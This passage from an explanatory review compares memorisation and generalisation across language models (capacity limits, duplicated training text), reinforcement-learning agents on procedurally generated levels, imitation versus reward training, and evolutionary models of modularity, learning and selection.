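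Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model runs out of capacity, it has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns. A shortage of capacity may well have this effect, but models also generalise without one. Some arithmetic networks learned the rule when they had room to store the whole table several times, and diffusion models with hundreds of millions of weights generalised from a few thousand pictures before they started copying the pictures.

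### Too much text to recognise a single passage

A model usually predicts a passage it has stored better than similar text it has never seen, so someone who knows its loss on a passage can try to guess whether that passage was in the training set. Morris and colleagues used their small models to predict how well such guesses would work, then tested the prediction on larger models. The table gives their results for a model with 1.56 billion weights. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The second column shows the model's total capacity, at 3.6 bits per weight, divided by the number of sequences.

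| Training sequences | Capacity per sequence | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 77 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 171 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens has only about 0.12 bits of capacity per 64 tokens, so guesses about an average passage should be no better than chance. Only the amount of text changed from row to row in these experiments, so that change caused the decline.

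Models trained on very small sets could also complete every training sequence exactly when given the first 32 of its 64 tokens. The share of training sequences completed fell as the training set grew, but not to zero. With the largest sets, the models completed almost the same share of unseen sequences, so the remaining successes needed no memorising.

### Why repeated passages remain

Morris and colleagues' result applies to text without duplicates. On the web, the same licence, news report or product description can appear thousands of times. If storing text took three bits per token (an invented rate), a 50-token passage would take up 150 bits and reduce the training loss by up to 150 bits each time it appeared. Storing a passage that appeared 1,000 times would reduce the loss by up to 150,000 bits, compared with 150 for a passage of the same length that appeared once. A model that can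 store only a small part of its training text therefore reduces its loss most by storing passages that recur.

Repetition should also make a passage quicker to memorise. Favero and colleagues argue that a picture's training signal in a diffusion model is proportional to its share of the data. By the same reasoning, a passage that appears 100 times in the training set would give 100 times the signal of a passage that appears once, although their experiments did not test this. Training on the whole data set more times would not change any passage's share.

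In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition in the training data affects memorisation in models of up to six billion weights. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested about 500,000 passages, chosen so that those with many copies were well represented.

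The models rarely completed passages that appeared only a few times. The share they completed rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from ten copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This is a correlation, and passages with many copies also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, another family of models memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because many in the first group were mainly blank space and so were easy to predict.

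Removing the duplicates and retraining gives a better test. Katherine Lee and colleagues had trained three models of 1.5 billion weights, one on a large collection of web pages and two on versions of it with duplicates removed in different ways. Carlini and colleagues tested all three on passages repeated in the original collection. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained on the original collection completed 3.6 per cent and the model trained without exact duplicates completed 1.2 per cent. Since the models differed only in their training text, the duplicates caused most of this memorising.

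Removing duplicates did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the method missed many near-copies, since two versions of a page that differ in a date or a name are not exact duplicates. Later experiments by Morris and colleagues support this explanation. When they cut deduplicated documents into 64-token pieces, 1 to 2 per cent of the sequences became new duplicates, which they had to remove to measure copying accurately.

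### Larger models and longer prompts

Larger models also completed more passages in Carlini and colleagues' tests. In the sample with many repeated passages, a model with ten times as many weights completed 19 percentage points more of them. To check that larger models were not just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a model of similar size trained on the Pile, so most of the difference came from having seen the passages.

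The figures are much lower for a random sample of the Pile, in which most passages have few copies. With a prompt of 950 tokens, the smallest model, with 125 million weights, completed 4 per cent of passages and the largest completed 7 per cent. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 2 per cent. The models within each family were trained on the same text, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on size. The effect of size agrees with the results for diffusion models, in which wider networks began to copy after fewer steps.

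These percentages depend on how much of the passage the tester already knows. The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages in the repeated sample when given 50 tokens, and 65 per cent when given 450. A test with short prompts will therefore miss much of what a model has memorised, and the tester may need the original text to find it.

The test can also miss copying because it accepts only one continuation. Carlini and colleagues searched the whole training collection for the models' outputs on passages with 100 copies. They found that 15.8 per cent of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6 per cent appeared somewhere in the collection. The additional matches came from different documents that contained the same opening.

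Such a search requires access to the training data. Carlini and colleagues ran the same passages through the OPT models, which had trained on a modified, deduplicated version of the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion weights memorised less of the original Pile than the smallest model trained on it, despite having more than 500 times as many weights. Careful cleaning could explain this, but so could the other changes to the text, and the researchers could not tell which without OPT's exact training set.

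## Do varied environments and reward push agents and evolving populations towards general strategies?

Models that predict text or pictures learn from data that people have already collected. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in a game or another environment) produces its own training data, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Reward depends on success at a task rather than on matching a given answer, but this does not always favour general strategies. If the agent meets the same few situations over and over, remembering which moves worked earns as much reward as learning how to play.

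### Thousands of levels to learn one game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game they designed, to measure how much agents memorise. A character starts at the left of a level and must avoid fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the right, which gives the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted and keep some for testing. They trained each agent for 256 million time steps, using sets of 100 to 16,000 levels for some and an unlimited supply for one more. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by agents with a small network and with a deeper one.

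| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them but only two-thirds of new ones, and some of the new ones were probably easy enough to complete without much skill. The agent with an unlimited supply played about two million levels. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times. Within each column, the network and the length of training stayed the same, so the set of levels determined how far the agent memorised. This is experimental evidence against claim C, that a learner's preference is the same whatever the data.

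The network mattered too. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network almost closed the gap, while the small one was still 12 points short. The larger network generalised better here, whereas larger language models and image generators memorised more. With 500 training levels, weight penalties, dropout and random coloured rectangles over the picture all improved scores on new levels. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these, perhaps because a memorised series of moves stops working once one move goes wrong.

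The number of levels needed depended on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes completed 92 per cent of those and 68 per cent of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The difficulty of memorising more levels can account for the fall. The researchers attribute the rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which lets agents learn skills on some levels that help them on others.

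In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In another experiment, the agent always started on the same first level and had to complete each level to reach the next, much as in the Atari games long used to test agents. Agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

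Later researchers turned these results into a standard test. According to *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the common practice is to train on 200 levels of each Procgen game and test on the full range of levels. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared several training methods on 500 CoinRun levels and used an agent trained on unlimited levels as the gold standard. In such tests, researchers keep the environment fixed and look for a better learner. The original level counts come from small networks trained from scratch on one game at a time, so they are not a guide to how many levels current agents need.

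### Imitation and reward on the same puzzles

Reward alone did not stop CoinRun agents from memorising. But researchers have often found that language models generalise better when they learn from reward than from imitation. They learn by imitation in supervised fine-tuning, where a model already trained on a large collection of text learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards the correct ones.

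Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two on a model with 11 billion weights. In their card game, the model had to combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the rule each time. For instance, a jack, a king and two 2s make 24 as 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the training rule, but need a different sum, such as 11 + 13 + 2 − 2, under the test rule. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It was trained with compass directions such as "north" and tested with relative ones such as "left".

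Some versions presented the task in words and others in pictures. In the picture versions, the researchers also kept the rules but changed the images, switching from black suits to red or from New York to other cities. The table shows percentage accuracy on the changed tasks. In the two rows with new directions, accuracy is measured for each step of a route.

| Change at test | Before | After imitation | After reward |
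|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, in pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, in words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Both kinds of training started from the same model, and they used equal amounts of computing for the rule changes. Imitation made the model worse in every row of the table, while reward made it better. The gains under new card values were small, though, and the model still failed on about 85 per cent of hands.

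Other parts of the training also helped. The model could revise an answer after a checking program had commented on it. In a separate comparison on the card game, accuracy under the new rule rose by 6.0 points when the model trained with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one. The model had also been trained on some imitation before the reward training began. Without this step, it rambled, and every attempt to train it with reward failed. After too much imitation, however, training with reward could not restore its ability to follow the new rule.

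In the largest fall in the table, from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, the model lost an ability it already had. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of imitation and reward test for this kind of loss rather than for new abilities. It also notes that some of the imitation runs were short and that Chu and colleagues' runs included no long worked solutions, differences that could affect the result.

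### An instruction that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked for the cause of the collapse. They repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained the model to imitate solutions that used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested it with prompts that renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. Accuracy on this test usually rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero, as Chu and colleagues had found.

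The researchers then gave the model the new instruction but scored its answers by the old one. In Sokoban, it did about as well as on the training task. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had stopped using the part of the prompt that named the moves. That part had been identical in every training example, so the model could ignore it without doing worse in training. Ku and colleagues' small transformers likewise stored information that stayed the same and used the prompt for information that kept changing.

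To change this, Lin and colleagues named the four moves with random words, drawn afresh for each training example. In the card game, they varied the values of the jack, queen and king. The models now did much better with instructions they had never seen. When the researchers again scored answers by the old instruction, the success rate collapsed, which confirms that the models had begun to follow the prompt. The models still learned by plain imitation and only the data had changed, so most of the original failure on new instructions came from the lack of variety.

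Varied prompts did not make the models good at harder puzzles, such as Sokoban on a larger grid with a second box. For that, they needed to imitate worked solutions instead of bare answers. Models trained with both varied prompts and worked solutions matched or beat the ones trained with reward. So imitation can produce general behaviour when the examples are good enough, but reward helped to make these examples, which were the correct answers of a model that the researchers had first trained with reward on the same tasks.

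### How many solutions to each problem?

Reward training also provides more varied data, since the model makes several attempts at each problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this explains its advantage over imitation. They trained a model with seven billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reward training raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Training it to imitate one correct solution per problem produced a lower score, but the reward-trained model had made eight attempts at each problem.

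The researchers therefore trained the imitating model on as many correct solutions as the reward-trained model had produced during its training, about 39,000, and it performed nearly as well. Adding some 98,000 wrong attempts made the two about equal, possibly because a solution with a wrong final answer still contains useful steps. Imitation did best, and better than reward, when 90 per cent of the solutions came from the reward-trained model and 10 per cent from a larger model. Hou and colleagues chose this mixture from three by comparing results on the same tests, which may slightly overstate its performance.

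A language model labelled the methods used in the extra solutions, which came to 138. A few methods were common and most were rare. Larger sets of solutions covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on larger sets used those methods more often, and successfully, on the other reasoning tasks. A rare method can help with problems that look quite different from the ones it was learned on, whereas a rare example in Feldman's theory helps with similar examples.

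Part of the difference between imitation and reward in these averages may have little to do with reasoning. On one multiple-choice test, the model that imitated the larger model's solutions scored 1.1 per cent, compared with 9.2 for the original model and 45.7 for the reward-trained one. Guessing would give a score far above 1.1 per cent, which suggests that the imitating model often failed to put its answer in the required form. The best examples also came mostly from a model trained with reward, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

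The training objective also has some effect on generalisation. The usual imitation loss for a word to which the model gives probability p is −log p, and the size of its slope with respect to p is 1/p. The slope is 50 times steeper for a word with a probability of 0.01 than for one with a probability of 0.5, so training puts the most emphasis on fitting the words the model rates least likely. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) multiplied the loss for each word by p, which cancels the 1/p. They report better results than ordinary imitation on several hard tests, including mathematics and programming.

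Still, variety in training explains more of the evidence than the choice between imitation and reward. CoinRun agents trained with reward memorised when they had few levels, and Lin and colleagues' models, trained by imitation, generalised once their prompts varied. A practical advantage of reward is that the model's own attempts supply some of the variety, but instructions and game levels stay the same unless the designers vary them.

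### Changing goals with shared parts

The term "selection pressure" comes from evolutionary biology, where it means that some inherited variants leave more offspring than others and so become more common. A population, too, can adapt narrowly to its past surroundings or adapt in a way that works in new ones. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that simulated circuits evolved separate modules when the goals set for them kept changing but shared sub-goals.

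A small example shows why shared sub-goals should have this effect. Suppose a circuit has four on–off inputs and its goal alternates. Under the first goal, it should switch on only if the first two inputs differ from each other and the last two do as well. Under the second, it should switch on if at least one pair differs. The correct output changes for eight of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that handled each input separately would need eight changes at each switch of goal. In a modular circuit, one part compares the first pair, another compares the second and a third combines the results, so only the third part has to change. Selection for quick adjustment therefore favours the modular circuit. If the two goals shared no sub-goal, keeping the comparing parts would bring no such advantage.

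Modular circuits do not necessarily generalise, but Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, cites a later study by Parter and colleagues which found that circuits evolved under varying conditions also generalised to new ones.

*Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2026) helps to separate the effect of varied training tasks from the effect of tasks that share parts. Each task gave a neural network two cues, one for the feature of an object to judge (such as colour or shape) and one for the finger to respond with. Three features and three fingers made nine possible tasks. Networks trained on three tasks saw each feature with only one finger, and they got about a quarter of answers right on new combinations. After training on six tasks, an ordinary network got 49 per cent right, and networks designed to pick out one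 cue at a time got between 66 and 95 per cent.

Training on six tasks also meant twice as many training examples as training on three. With four features and four fingers, though, the researchers could keep the number of tasks at eight and vary only how the tasks overlapped. For instance, two features might appear only with two of the fingers, and the other two features only with the other two fingers. How well the tasks were connected strongly affected how well the networks handled new combinations, especially for networks that could attend to one cue at a time. The environment has to contain parts that recur in different combinations, and the learner has to be able to separate them.

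### When is it worth learning within a lifetime?

*Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) uses a mathematical model to work out how an animal should divide a limited memory between innate and learned responses. Each memory slot holds the response to one stimulus, such as a type of food or predator. An innate slot holds a permanent response that is always right. A learned slot can hold the response to any stimulus the animal has met recently, but that response is less reliable, and the animal forgets it if the stimulus does not come up again soon.

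There are N stimuli altogether, but only a block of B of them is around at any time. At each step, a new block replaces the current one with probability γ. Turning one innate slot into a learned one pays if

r(N − m + 1)(L − U) > C − U

r = γ/N + (1 − γ)/B

where C is the payoff for an innate response, L for a learned one and U for a guess, and r is the chance of meeting the same stimulus twice in a row. The right-hand side is what the animal loses by giving up one perfect response. On the left is what it gains from being able to learn about all the stimuli it has no innate response to.

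The 20 slots and the payoffs of 10, 5.5 and 1 in the table come from the researchers' calculations. The block changes once every ten steps on average. The left-hand side must be larger than 9.

| Stimuli altogether | Stimuli in a block | Left-hand side | Does a learned slot pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 8.7 | No |
| 400 | 10 | 155 | Yes |
| 400 | 200 | 8.1 | No |

In this model, learning evolves when there are far more stimuli than slots, provided that individual stimuli recur for a while. It evolves even though every generation faces the same set of stimuli, because there are too many to inherit a response to each. Earlier theories held that learning evolves only if conditions change between generations.

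Dridi and Lehmann's result is about where to store answers. In their model, a learned response is still an entry in a lookup table, though one that can be rewritten, and nothing an animal learns about one stimulus helps it with another. The argument is purely mathematical, but it leads to the testable prediction that species that live longer, range more widely or have finer senses should be better at learning, because they meet more kinds of stimulus.

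### Selection without a rule to find

In Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, the organisms do respond by a rule, and the question is how complicated a rule selection favours. They start from the replicator equation, a standard model of selection:

new share of type i ∝ old share of type i × fitness of type i

Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis in the same way that selection updates a type's share of a population, with the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis in place of fitness. If two types are equally common and one has twice the fitness of the other, their shares become two-thirds and one-third. The probabilities of two equally likely hypotheses change in the same way if the evidence is twice as probable under one as under the other.

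In the simulations, each organism was a formula that turned environmental cues, such as temperature, into a response. Complexity was the number of adjustable values in the formula. Another formula of the same kind gave the ideal response, and random noise also affected fitness. In nearly every generation, the fittest organism was one of the most complex. Yet the type that eventually took over usually had about the same complexity as the ideal formula, even though the simulation did not penalise complexity.

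This happened because a different complex type was fittest each time. Suppose each of ten complex types has a fitness of 0.9 in a different one of ten generations and 0.3 in the other nine, while a simple type always has a fitness of 0.6. The fittest type in every generation is complex, but if all the types start in equal numbers, the simple type is about 340 times as numerous as any complex type after ten generations. Rappeport and Nitzan call adaptation to such temporary conditions "overfitness", by analogy with overfitting.

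When the simulation replaced the ideal formula with a new random one often enough, even simpler organisms won, with fewer adjustable values than the environment called for. Selection needs time to find the best of the complex types, and each change restarted the search. This is compatible with the finding that changing goals favour reusable parts, because the formulas here shared no structure to discover, and doing well under one didn't predict doing well under the next. The simple organisms won because they did less badly on average, not because they had found a strategy that works everywhere.

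The match with Bayes' rule is exact, but it covers only selection among existing types. Rappeport and Nitzan created every organism at random at the start and left out mutation. Gradient descent differs from both selection and mutation because it adjusts a single network. A result about one of these processes may therefore suggest what to look for in another, but it does not prove that the same result holds there.

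### Do larger regulatory networks generalise better?

Frank draws a much bolder conclusion from machine learning. Genes switch one another on and off in networks, and he treats the strengths of these connections as adjustable parameters, like a neural network's weights. In his analogy, the environments a lineage has lived through are the training data, and new environments are the test. Very large neural networks can do better on new data than smaller ones, as in double descent, so he argues that larger regulatory networks should also find more general solutions.

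His first main reason is that when many settings fit the past equally well, simple and smooth ones take up more of the space of possibilities, so a search is more likely to find one of them. His second is that extra parameters give a network room to keep accidental features of the past apart from lasting ones. He therefore predicts that yeast should generalise more than bacteria, and many-celled organisms more than single-celled ones. He also expects older circuits to generalise better than recent ones, because double descent can happen during training.

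Frank presents no new data, and the steps from neural networks to genes are open to doubt. Even in machine learning, some large linear models and image generators do no better on new data than smaller ones. It is also unclear what counts as one training example for a lineage, so nobody can say which organisms would lie beyond the interpolation threshold. Comparing yeast with bacteria would not settle the matter either, because they differ in much more than the size of their regulatory networks.

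Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations seem to show the opposite, since organisms with more parameters than the environment required did worse. But the simulations drew those parameters at random and never let mutation improve them, so nothing could guide a complex organism towards a smooth solution, and Frank's argument depends on that step. A fairer test would let mutation and selection shape simulated networks of several sizes over the same history, then compare them in new environments that share some of that history's structure and in others that share none.
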